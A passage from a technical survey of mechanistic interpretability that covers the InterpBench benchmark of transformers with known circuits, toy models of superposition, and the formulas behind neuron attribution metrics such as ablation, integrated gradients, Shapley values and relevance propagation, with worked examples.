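| Behaviour loss | The network's ordinary output with the correct answer | A network that handles swaps well but fails on ordinary inputs |
| IIT loss | The outputs of the network and the program after the same swap | Correct answers by a different route through the assigned parts |
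| Strictness loss | The output after swapping a part with no role with the correct answer for the base | Hidden work by parts that should not matter |

The strictness loss does not force the unassigned parts to output zero. A part can add the same constant on every input, because swapping one copy of a constant for another changes nothing. It can also behave differently on inputs unlike the training data.

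### InterpBench and its known circuits

InterpBench contains 86 transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained with strict IIT. Eighty-five follow programs compiled with Tracr. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. The remaining model performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". It follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers found in GPT-2 small, an early language model.

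Each MLP in the compiled model corresponds to the MLP in the same layer of the new model. Each attention head, one of the units that work in parallel in an attention layer, corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new model. The new models have up to four heads per layer, while Tracr's models usually have one or two, so some heads in the new models have no role. Most models took one to eight hours to train on a single graphics processor.

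The main evaluation covers 16 of the Tracr-based models and the IOI model. On validation data, those 16 models all reached 100% interchange accuracy, and swapping a part that had no role never changed their answers. Gupta and colleagues then replaced one head or MLP at a time on test data and recorded how often the output changed.

Swapping parts outside the circuit changed the output at most 9% of the time, and usually never. In 11 of the 17 models, swapping any part inside the circuit changed the output essentially every time. The known structure is an imperfect reference even here, since a model that copies its input had a part inside the circuit with no measurable effect. Models trained without the strictness loss did worse, with several parts outside the circuit affecting the output.

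The circuit that people had found in GPT-2 small stood out much less clearly. Swapping a part inside it had an average effect of 0.028, compared with 0.009 for a part outside, and some outside parts had larger effects than some inside ones.

Replacing activations with their averages separated parts inside the circuit from parts outside it about as well as swaps did, but replacing them with zero did not. In a model that compares the shares of opening and closing brackets, setting the median part outside the circuit to zero changed the output 75% of the time. This could be because zeroing a part also removes any constant contribution it makes. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely accurate, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

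A harder test simultaneously replaced every part outside the circuit with its average. Accuracy was between 63% and 100% for the 14 models that choose among categories, but it was 52.5% and 0% for the two that output a number. The model with 0% accuracy was the Tracr example program, which computes the fraction of "x"s. An answer counted as wrong if it changed by 0.05 or more. Even with a tolerance of 0.25, which is generous for a number between 0 and 1, accuracy was only 84.1%. If the outside parts had contributed only constants, replacing them with their averages would have changed nothing.

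### How realistic the weights are

Gupta and colleagues compared the weight distributions of three models with that of a naturally trained transformer for the same fraction program. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 6.87 for the compiled model, 0.16 for the strict IIT model and 0.12 for the model trained with plain IIT.

They also ran a circuit-discovery method at various settings on each kind of model, removed the parts it rejected, and recorded how accuracy changed. Over five programs, the resulting accuracies correlated with those of natural models at an average of 0.80 for strict IIT, 0.86 for plain IIT and 0.57 for Tracr.

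These signs are useful but inconclusive. Shuffling the numbers in a weight matrix would destroy the computation without changing their distribution. The strict IIT models also had very small gradients, possibly because they were trained until they were perfect. Gradient-based metrics could therefore do worse on them for reasons that have little to do with ordinary networks.

### How circuit-discovery methods ranked

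A circuit-discovery method is meant to find the connections that carry out a task. Gupta and colleagues tested five such methods on the 16 main models. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random connection from the true circuit ranks above a random one from outside it. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) did best overall.

| Method | How it finds the circuit | p-value against ACDC | Effect size in favour of ACDC |
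|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Works backwards from the output and removes connections that matter little | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) with integrated gradients | Estimates each connection's effect from gradients at several points | 0.099 | 0.555 |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | Learns which connections to keep | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| Subnetwork probing on heads and MLPs | Learns which whole components to keep | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
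| EAP | Estimates each connection's effect from one gradient | 0.00006 | 0.91 |

The effect size is roughly the chance that a random ACDC result scores higher than a random result from the other method, so 0.5 is a tie. ACDC clearly outperforms plain EAP and probing on whole components. An earlier comparison, which used circuits that people had found by hand, did not clearly separate ACDC from subnetwork probing.

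The evidence for the other two comparisons is weaker than Gupta and colleagues suggest. They call ACDC substantially better than both forms of subnetwork probing, but the effect size of 0.541 is too low to count as even a small effect on the scale they use. They also say that EAP with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC because the difference was not significant, but with only 16 models, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

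*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* later reran the methods on 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench, and found that their ranking depends on how they are scored. EAP with integrated gradients had the highest median AUROC when the comparison used circuits at ten fixed levels of sparsity, but ACDC came first when the comparison used every available threshold.

A method can also have a high AUROC and still find a poor circuit. In the same test, the typical true circuit contained only 5.7% of the connections. The paper's own method had a median AUROC of 0.946, but when it was limited to the number of connections in the true circuit, a median of only 53% of its choices were correct.

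The 86 models also amount to far fewer than 86 independent tests. The same paper started with the 84 InterpBench models that have compiled programs and no known relation to the IOI task. It dropped one because the released file was defective and 48 because they had the same circuits as eight of the models it kept. Many of the circuits are tiny. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* counts 163 components with a role across 84 circuits, or about two per circuit.

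Known circuits also let researchers check the scores they use when the true circuit is unknown. A common one is faithfulness, which here means how closely the output matches the original after replacing everything outside a proposed circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, altered the known circuits of ten InterpBench models without changing the circuits' size. On unseen inputs, with activations outside the circuit swapped, the known circuits gave the same answers as the full models at least 97.33% of the time.

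For a model that exchanges neighbouring elements of a sequence, they compared the known circuit with each altered one. In 71.7% of these pairs, faithfulness with zero ablation was higher for the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well, and that circuit was worse at reproducing them by an average of 61 percentage points. With swaps instead of zero ablation, this happened in 1.1% of pairs.

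Researchers have since used strict IIT to make their own test models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) trained the same program into transformers with two to six layers and two to eight heads. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes an IOI model made with strict IIT.

InterpBench's main limitation for testing neuron metrics is that it assigns roles to whole heads and MLPs. For example, the key may specify that an MLP computes whether a letter is "x", but not what each neuron in the MLP contributes. Gupta and colleagues suggest training future models at a finer level. They also say that their models, which perform one task each, have too few features to show superposition.

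### Several circuits through one MLP

A follow-up project in 2024, which involved one of InterpBench's authors, tried to produce polysemantic neurons by training several circuits into the same transformer. It used four simple tasks:

- deciding whether a string of brackets is balanced
- deciding whether it has more left brackets than right ones
- removing repeated letters that stand next to each other
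- removing every letter that has appeared before

A marker at the start of each input identified the task, and a separate attention head read the marker. The circuits had their own attention heads but shared MLPs, in the hope that gradient descent would use some neurons for more than one task.

The tasks did not all use the same symbols, so swapping the task marker could leave the bracket program with a symbol that has no meaning there, such as the letter "c". The researchers replaced any such symbol with a random one that the task does use.

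The bracket task also needed special data, because nearly all random strings of brackets are unbalanced. A network could score about 99% by always answering "unbalanced", and most swaps would not change the right answer. The researchers therefore made a data set with many balanced strings and several kinds of unbalanced ones.

They also changed the training procedure:

- **One update instead of three.** InterpBench had updated the weights separately for each loss term. The new version added the terms together and made one update. This had worked poorly before, but it succeeded once the researchers shortened the optimiser's memory of past gradients by lowering one of its settings, β₂, from 0.999 to 0.9.
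- **Joint swaps.** The strictness loss had swapped one part without a role at a time. Two such parts could then back each other up, with one doing the work whenever the procedure swapped the other. The new version swapped each of these parts with a probability of 50%, so it often swapped several at once.
- **Different weights and learning rate.** The behaviour and strictness losses each had a weight of 0.4, against 1 for the IIT loss. The learning rate fell steadily from 0.001 to 0.0002.
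- **A fuller check.** Interchange accuracy became an average over all parts with a role, where the earlier code had checked only one part for each batch of validation data.

Gupta and colleagues adopted the combined loss and the joint swaps for the 69 models they added to InterpBench after the main evaluation. The follow-up researchers also reviewed the existing tasks and found that some did not work as intended and others required only memorisation.

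The researchers ran out of time to test whether any neuron in their models was polysemantic, and published the models hoping that they contained such neurons. The training established only that each shared MLP as a whole takes part in several circuits.

This matters when the models are used as ground truth. Suppose an MLP has 100 neurons and serves two tasks. Gradient descent could give each task 50 neurons of its own or use all 100 for both. The loss is the same in both cases, because every swap replaces the whole MLP. If a tester assumes that the neurons are polysemantic when each serves only one task, a metric that correctly classifies them as monosemantic will fail the test.

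The researchers noticed a version of this problem themselves. They had planned to run sparse autoencoders on the models, and recognized that if the expected features did not appear, the autoencoder might have failed to find them or the training might not have produced the intended structure.

A tester would therefore have to check each neuron's role first. Checking whether a neuron is active in two tasks would not be enough. Both bracket tasks depend on the difference between the numbers of left and right brackets, so a neuron that tracks only this difference could be active in both and still be monosemantic.

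### Toy models of superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) chose the features but let training determine the neurons' roles. Their networks are small enough that these roles can be read from the trained weights.

The input is a list of n numbers, each of which counts as a feature. A feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the n features into m hidden numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct them:

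h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is a matrix of weights, and Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. Each feature i has an importance Iᵢ, and the loss adds up the weighted errors over all features and training examples:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

The simplest case has two equally important features and one hidden number. The network can store one feature and ignore the other, with W = (1, 0), or store both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). Each feature is present with probability p = 1 − S.

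If the network ignores the second feature, its best output for that feature is the average value, p/2, and the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4. If it stores both features with no bias, it makes errors only when both are present, and the expected loss is p²/3. Ignoring the second feature gives a lower loss when p = 1 (0.083 against 0.333), but storing both gives a much lower loss when p = 0.1 (0.003 against 0.031).

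This version cannot be used to test neuron metrics, because its hidden numbers have no fixed roles. Rotating them all together changes W but leaves every output the same. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)

Each row of W now corresponds to a neuron and each column to a feature. When feature j is present alone at full strength, neuron i has an activation of ReLU(Wᵢⱼ), so a row with positive weights is the neuron's influence profile. A negative weight has an effect only when another feature activates the neuron. If a row is (1, −0.6), the second feature does nothing alone, but it lowers the activation from 1 to 0.4 when the first is also present.

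The main experiment with this version had ten features, five neurons and importances that fell by a quarter from each feature to the next. At low sparsity, the neurons were monosemantic. As sparsity rose, some became polysemantic while others still represented one feature each, and with further increases the neurons represented more and more features. A designer can therefore get different mixtures of roles by changing the sparsity S, but cannot choose which neuron gets which role.

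The published pictures are cleaner than a typical result, because Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity and showed the one with the lowest loss. W can be read from any of these networks, so a test of metrics does not need the best one and should include ordinary runs too.

This model has an odd weakness, which is that the hidden ReLU does not help with the task. Given a bias in the hidden layer, training made the bias large enough to keep the neurons positive, where a ReLU has no effect. Elhage and colleagues therefore designed another task in which the network needs the ReLU. Features range from −1 to 1, and the network has to output their absolute values, using separate weights for input and output:

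h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Without superposition, each feature needs two neurons, one for positive and one for negative values. A network with three features and six neurons learned this arrangement. With 100 features and 40 neurons, each neuron represented one feature when the features were dense, and the network used superposition when they were sparse. At intermediate sparsity, the most important features tended to have monosemantic neurons. Many other neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights.

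Such neurons are a good test for metrics that use only the strongest activations, because nearly all of those come from the primary feature. The size of a weight can also mislead, because doubling all of a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Only the proportions within a row are meaningful. Elhage and colleagues rescaled each neuron to make its largest input weight 1.

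Even the proportions do not show what a neuron contributes to the output. One reported pattern has input weights of 2 and −0.5 for two features, and output weights of 0.5 and 2. If the first feature is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, and it adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to that feature's output. If the second feature is −1, the activation is 0.5, and the neuron adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the second output. The neuron produces the full correct output for both features, although the first activates it four times as strongly.

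The first feature also adds an unwanted 2 × 2 = 4 to the second output, which another neuron suppresses. An attribution metric that measures the total effect on the second output would therefore include both the neuron's useful contribution and an error that the rest of the network corrects.

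## How the influence metrics are computed

The same formulas can measure a feature's influence on a neuron or a neuron's influence on an output. Below, h is the actual value of the source (the feature or the neuron's activation), h′ is the baseline value that replaces it, and y is the target (the neuron's activation or an output, such as the log probability of the next word).

Two tiny networks show how the metrics differ. In both, neurons a and b each have an activation of 1 and feed one output.

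AND: y = ReLU(a + b − 1)

OR: y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

If each neuron is either 0 or 1, the AND network outputs 1 only when both neurons are 1, and the OR network outputs 1 when at least one is. The metrics give different results for these networks even though we know exactly how they work.

### Activation differences and correlation

The simplest feature-influence metric compares a neuron's average activation on inputs with and without a feature:

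D = mean(activation with the feature) − mean(activation without it)

Correlation uses the same data but puts the result on a scale from −1 to 1. Both metrics take little compute, because one forward pass (an ordinary run of the network on an input) gives the activations of all neurons.

With ordinary texts, D may reflect only a correlation, as with the accent neuron that looks like a French detector. But if the inputs come in pairs that differ only in the feature, D measures the feature's causal effect on the neuron for those pairs. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, built such pairs, including "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", to study how language models match verbs to subjects. In a synthetic network, the designer can often switch a feature on and off directly, so D is an easy way to calculate a true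 influence profile.

However, D contains no information about the output, so it can be large even for a disconnected neuron.

### Ablating one neuron

To ablate a neuron, a researcher replaces its activation with the baseline, lets everything downstream recompute, and records the change:

effect = y(h) − y(h′)

This metric sets a neuron to zero and scores it by how much the output falls. It is causal because it measures the effect of actually changing the network. In the AND network, setting a to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0, so a scores 1. The same is true of b, so the scores add up to 2 although the output is only 1. In the OR network, setting either neuron alone to zero leaves the output the same, so both score 0 although together they produce the whole output.

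Something close to the OR case occurs in language models. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that raise the probability of words starting with a vowel after "an". They switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, then removed neurons from the group of six. Removing any one of them left the prediction almost unchanged, with a KL divergence of 0.06 to 0.07 from the original. Removing all six raised the divergence to 4.56. The strongest neuron could nearly produce the prediction without the other five, with a divergence of 0.68, but when they were present, removing it had as little effect as removing any of the others.

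Other groups have little redundancy. In one group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Single ablation requires a lot of computation because it takes one forward pass per component, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution*. Components also need not combine additively, so a complete account of n components would take 2ⁿ passes. The model in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* has 250,880 MLP neurons, so ablating each one separately would take 250,880 passes for every input.

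The effects can also be too small to measure. In that model, ablating one neuron had a median effect of 0.000024, while changes the size of rounding errors produced effects of about 0.0001. Ablation is exact in principle, but at this scale the result for a typical neuron is mostly numerical noise.

### Activation times gradient

The gradient ∂y/∂h is the rate at which the target changes when the source changes very slightly. A backward pass, which works from the output back through the network, calculates it for all neurons at once. Multiplying the gradient by the distance to the baseline gives an estimate of the ablation effect:

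score = (h − h′) × ∂y/∂h

With a baseline of zero, this metric simplifies to activation times gradient. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a first-order approximation of ablating the neuron to zero. It assumes that the output would keep changing at its current rate as the activation falls to zero.

The assumption holds in the two example networks. Both neurons score 1 in the AND network and 0 in the OR network, the same as with ablation. The assumption fails when the gradient changes between zero and the neuron's actual activation. Suppose h = 3 and y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h), so the output stops rising once h reaches 1. The gradient at h = 3 is zero, so the score is zero, but ablation would reduce the output by 1. If y = ReLU(h − 2) instead, the score is 3, but ablation would again reduce the output by 1.

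When h′ comes from a second input, the method is called attribution patching. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the method's two factors with singular and plural subjects. The activation difference is large for a neuron that distinguishes "key" from "keys", the gradient is large for a neuron that can change the model's answer, and a neuron needs both to get a high score.

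Onami and colleagues ranked neurons by activation times gradient in seven language models and set the top 0.5% to zero. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced accuracy on school-level mathematics problems from 80.1% to 0.8%, while suppressing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.9%. Suppressing only the top 100 neurons made little difference in the models where they tested this. The ranking therefore finds neurons that matter collectively, but these results do not confirm individual neurons' scores. The random controls also gave erratic results. In GPT-OSS-20B, suppressing random neurons raised accuracy on a test of physical common sense from 11% to 39%.

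### Integrated gradients and conductance

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at one point with its average along a path from the baseline to the actual value:

score = (h − h′) × (average of ∂y/∂h along the path)

As a and b rise together from 0 to 1, the AND network's output stays at zero until both reach 0.5 and then rises at a rate of 1 with respect to each neuron. The average gradient, and so each neuron's score, is 0.5. In the OR network, the rate is 1 in the first half and zero in the second, so each neuron again scores 0.5. In each network, the two scores add up to the total change in the output, a property called completeness.

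These results depend on moving both neurons together. If a moves alone while b stays at 1, the average gradient times the distance equals the ablation effect, because adding up a rate of change along a path gives the total change. Scoring each neuron this way gives 1 each for AND and 0 each for OR. "Integrated gradients" can therefore mean either dividing the output among neurons or calculating an ablation effect indirectly.

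Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, distinguish three versions for neurons inside a network:

| Version | What moves along the path | How it combines gradients and activations |
|---|---|---|
| IG-activations | The neuron's own activation | Total change in the neuron × average gradient |
| IG-inputs | The network's input | Total change in the neuron × average gradient |
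| Conductance | The network's input | Sum over steps of the neuron's change at that step × the gradient at that step |

The formula for IG-activations changes one neuron's activation at a time, so its scores should match those from ablation. But a separate path for every neuron would take even more compute than ablation. An implementation that scores thousands of neurons in a few passes therefore has to change many activations together, and its scores no longer match those from ablation.

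The other two versions can disagree even on the AND network. Suppose a rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the input's path, and b does the same in the second half. While a rises, b is still 0 and the output does not change, so conductance scores a as 0 and b as 1. IG-inputs multiplies each neuron's total change of 1 by an average gradient of 0.5, so both score 0.5. Arora, Wu and colleagues consider conductance arguably the most principled of the three, but note that recent benchmarks do not use it.

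The metrics' names also don't reliably identify their formulas. Onami and colleagues describe conductance as integrating along a straight line in the neuron's own activation, which is listed as IG-activations in the table above. If a study reports only "integrated gradients" or "conductance", readers can't be sure which formula it used.

All versions need several backward passes. Arora, Wu and colleagues used ten steps, and Yao and colleagues used eight. More steps make the average more accurate but take proportionally more compute.

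### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. For neurons, the calculation starts with every neuron at its baseline and switches them to their actual activations one at a time. A neuron's Shapley value is the change in the output when that neuron is switched, averaged over all possible orders.

With n neurons, let v(S) be the output when only the neurons in the set S have their actual activations. The value for neuron i is a sum over all sets S that do not contain it:

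φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the neurons in S come before i. In the AND network, a adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5. In the OR network, it adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which also gives 0.5.

Each v(S) is the result of an actual intervention, so an exact Shapley value is causal, but it is an average over many interventions rather than the effect of one. Computing it exactly for n neurons takes 2ⁿ forward passes, or 1,048,576 for twenty neurons, so researchers usually have to sample some of the orders.

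When the sources are features instead of neurons, v(S) must be defined more carefully. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes two definitions. The first replaces the missing features regardless of the features in S, while the second averages over the values that the missing features usually take alongside those in S. The two agree only when the features are independent. For example, if a neuron responds only to accented letters, "French" has no influence on it under the first definition but receives a positive score under the second, because knowing that a text is French raises the expected number of accents.

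### Several right answers for one circuit

A third network adds another complication. Exclusive-or (XOR) outputs 1 when exactly one of its neurons is 1:

XOR: y = ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)

With both neurons at 1 and a baseline of zero, the scores for each neuron are as follows.

| Metric | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Activation times gradient | 1 | 0 | −1 |
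| Integrated gradients, both neurons moving together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The zeros for XOR follow from completeness. The output is 0 at both the baseline and the actual activations, so there is no change in output to divide between the two neurons, even though switching either one off would raise the output to 1.

Averaging over inputs creates a similar problem for ablation. Suppose a and b are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Switching a from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when b is 0 and lowers it by 1 when b is 1. The average signed effect is 0, and so is the correlation between a and the output, even though switching a always changes the output. Averaging the absolute effects gives 1, but that average can't be used to tell a neuron that always raises the output from one that always lowers it.

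Even when a circuit is completely known, the correct score for each neuron therefore depends on what the score is for, so the designer has to decide that first. For the AND network, the correct scores are 1 and 1 for predicting what happens when one neuron fails, and 0.5 and 0.5 for dividing the output into shares. If a test used ablation effects as the correct scores, integrated gradients would appear to underestimate every AND neuron by half and overestimate every OR neuron, even though it had calculated its own quantity perfectly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two attribution methods is correct, since each rests on different assumptions.

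Each neuron's Shapley value is 0.5 in both the AND and the OR network, so nobody could use those scores to tell which network would still work after losing a neuron. *Matryoshka attribution* cites a more general 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which shows that methods that are both complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. The theorem gives anyone who plans to edit or remove neurons a reason for caution about both integrated gradients and Shapley values.

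### Relevance propagation

Activation times gradient is cheap but can be a poor estimate of an ablation in a deep network. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep its structure and replace the gradient with a coefficient, ρ, from layer-wise relevance propagation:

score = (h − h′) × ρ

The method calculates ρ by treating certain parts of the network as constants during the backward pass, which makes the network behave as if it were linear around the current input. The forward pass stays the same.

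| Operation | Problem with the ordinary gradient | Rule in RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth activation function, such as x × σ(x) | The slope at x can differ greatly from the average slope between 0 and x | Treat σ(x) as a constant |
| Normalisation, which divides by the overall size of the activations | Doubling all the activations changes nothing, so their scores cancel out | Treat the divisor as a constant |
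| Attention | The attention weights also depend on the input | Treat the attention weights as constants |
| Multiplication of two signals | The scores count the product twice | Halve the gradient |

The activation function in the first row is SiLU, x·σ(x), where σ(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with x. At x = −1, its output is −0.269 and its slope is 0.072, so activation times gradient gives −0.072. RelP uses σ(−1) = 0.269 as the slope and gets −0.269, the same value as an ablation to zero.

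For the last row, suppose two signals, 2 and 3, are multiplied to give 6. The gradient for each signal is the other signal, so multiplying each signal by its gradient gives both a score of 6, for a total of 12. Halving each score to 3 gives the correct total of 6.

These rules make no difference to the AND and OR networks. A ReLU either passes its input unchanged or blocks it, so treating it as a constant gives the ordinary gradient. RelP therefore also scores the neurons 1 and 1 for AND and 0 and 0 for OR. The scores add up to the network's output only if the constants in the formulas also receive scores, with −1 for the bias in the AND network and 1 for the constant term in the OR network. RelP thus approximates an ablation and, like an ablation, misses redundant neurons.

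Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both approximations with actual interventions on 100 pairs of prompts from the IOI task, which is to complete a sentence with the right name. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. They summed the scores over all dimensions of each MLP output, so the results do not show that RelP is equally accurate for single neurons.

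### Scores read from weights

It is also possible to calculate influence from the weights alone, without running the network on any data. Suppose one part of a transformer adds a vector u to the residual stream, and a later neuron multiplies the stream by its input weights v. The direct effect of the first on the second is their dot product:

virtual weight = u · v

Virtual weights are the only metric here that describes the connection for all inputs at once. But they neither measure nor approximate the effect of an ablation, since they contain no information about how often the source is active or whether the target's response reaches the output. Rescaling the network's weights can also change the virtual weights without changing the network's behaviour, as with the doubled and halved weights in the toy models of superposition.

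Superposition can also create virtual weights that have no effect on a neuron's output, and these can't be identified from the weights alone. For example, the three features stored in two dimensions as arrows 120 degrees apart have virtual weights of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 to a ReLU neuron whose input weights point along the first arrow. The designer wanted only the first weight. The other two exist because three arrows can't all be at right angles in two dimensions. If features two and three never occur together with feature one, the negative weights have no effect, because the ReLU turns a negative total into zero.

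In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found such interference in a trained one-layer transformer with about 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as about 331 million virtual weights between words or word fragments, positions, learned features and outputs. The largest virtual weight from the fragment "IN" to any output made "utions" more likely as the next fragment. In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this connection can only make the predictions worse.

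They scored the virtual weights in two further ways. *Helpfulness* is the average increase in the model's error when they remove a weight. *Effectiveness* estimates how much the weight changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse. If a weight adds an amount c to the score of one possible next fragment, which has probability p, its effectiveness on that input is roughly:

½ × p × (1 − p) × c²

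With c = 1 and p = 0.5, the effect is 0.125. With c = 2 and p = 0.001, it is 0.002. The second connection is twice as strong but has about a sixtieth of the effect, because the fragment was never a plausible continuation. The connection from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN".

Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights increased the model's error by only about 0.01 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), and removing 85% increased it by less than 0.1 nats. Pruning by size alone increased the error much more.

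A large weight does not establish influence, even when it is active. For one feature that responds to line breaks, the largest positive weights came from positions in the text, but a second path through the attention layer almost exactly cancelled them. The remainder was roughly constant, so it could not explain when the feature was active. Weights are still a reasonable place to look for candidate influences. For example, the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text led to sensible Chinese continuations.

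### Comparisons on language-model neurons

In November 2026, Shilov and colleagues compared eight scores on Llama-3.1-8B. They used each score to select the top five neurons in every layer for each of a million prompts, and an algorithm grouped neurons that were often selected together. A group counted as explaining a prompt if it passed three tests on some set of layers. Removing the group had to change the prediction substantially. Removing nearly all MLP neurons in those layers also had to change it substantially, but keeping the group and removing the others had to leave it nearly intact.

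| Score, using sizes without signs | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation times gradient | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation times size of output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Control: groups with shuffled members | 2.91% |

The remaining two scores used gradients of a different target and reached 8.88% and 8.74%. Scores that did not use the gradient did no better than shuffled groups, so a neuron's activation alone poorly predicted its effect on the output. The advantage of activation times gradient over the gradient alone is less clear. All three tests set neurons to zero, which is the intervention that activation times gradient approximates, so they may favour it. The result also depends on the grouping algorithm, and about nine tenths of the prompts remained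 unexplained.

In a second check, Shilov and colleagues used neurons that other researchers had already linked to arithmetic. The top 40 neurons by activation times gradient, out of 14,336 in the layer, included 17 of the 28 neurons for addition and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays. This is far above chance, but the reference neurons came from another interpretability method, not a designer.

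The evidence on RelP and integrated gradients is mixed. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that RelP selected better neurons for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's behaviour. They also call RelP the best method on *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, but their results there show an average error of 0.08 for both RelP and a plain gradient method, and 0.10 for IG-inputs. This comparison scores whole heads and MLPs, which may be why the plain gradient does so well. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that neuron circuits selected by RelP and integrated gradients were almost equally necessary for their tasks, scoring 0.50 and 0.49 respectively when the ablated neurons were set to zero.

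*Matryoshka attribution* found that much of the disagreement between methods is about the MLPs. The weaker gradient methods ranked MLPs differently from the stronger methods, which included actual interventions, but they ranked attention heads similarly.

In October 2026, Yao and colleagues checked RelP against integrated gradients on Pythia-1B, a small language model. The two methods shared 44 of their top 50 neurons for subject–verb agreement, and all 18 neurons in the final circuit were among the top 35 in both rankings. Two methods can give similar rankings and both be wrong, but Yao and colleagues used the scores only to choose candidate neurons, which they then tested with interventions.

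The standard version of RelP used here counted only a neuron's direct effect, excluding any influence that passed through later MLPs. This version and one that included that influence shared 42 of their top 50 neurons (84%), but only 356 of their top 1,024 (35%).

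## From influence scores to neuron roles

A metric gives each neuron an influence profile. To turn that profile into a role such as "monosemantic", a researcher has to decide how many features in it matter, and how many are too many to count as "a few". A bad decision can lead the researcher to assign the wrong role even when every score is accurate.

### A network with four features

Suppose a network receives four independent binary features, x₁ to x₄, each of which is 1 in half of the inputs and 0 in the rest. It has four hidden neurons:

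h₁ = ReLU(x₁)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃)

h₃ = ReLU(0.25x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.25x₃ + 0.25x₄)

h₄ = ReLU(x₄)

The output is h₁ + h₂ + h₃. The designer gave h₄ an outgoing weight of zero, which makes it a decoy.

No total is ever negative here, so the ReLUs have no effect and switching on a feature always changes a neuron by the same amount. Each neuron's influence profile is therefore its list of input weights.

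| Neuron | Influence profile | Effective number of features | Planted role | Average fall in output when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | Monosemantic | 0.5 |
| h₂ | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | Polysemantic | 1 |
| h₃ | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | Diffuse | 0.5 |
| h₄ | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | Monosemantic, disconnected | 0 |

The effective number of features turns a profile I into a count:

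N = (ΣI²)² / ΣI⁴

For h₂, this is (1 + 1)² / (1 + 1) = 2. For h₃, the squares add up to 0.25 and the fourth powers to 0.015625, so N = 0.0625 / 0.015625 = 4. A profile with n equal influences gives N = n, whatever their size. Rescaling a neuron's input weights, as in the toy models of superposition, therefore doesn't change N.

But N alone does not separate polysemantic neurons from diffuse ones. This network has only four features, so h₃ is diffuse, but a neuron with four equal influences in a network with 500 features would be polysemantic. The designer has to consider the number of features when setting the boundary.

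The profiles do not distinguish the decoy from h₁. Only the last column, an output-side score, shows that h₄ has no effect on the output. x₄ reaches the output only through h₃, but a researcher who looked only at the profiles might conclude that the network uses h₄ to process x₄.

Averaging an output-side score with the others can still hide a decoy. Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, studied ten neurons in CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Selectivity, which measures how well a neuron's activation separates images of its concept from other images, was close to its maximum of 1 and hardly varied between the neurons, partly because Bocini chose neurons with high selectivity. A composite score that also covered causal impact, robustness and human recognition varied more, with a standard deviation of about 14% of its mean.

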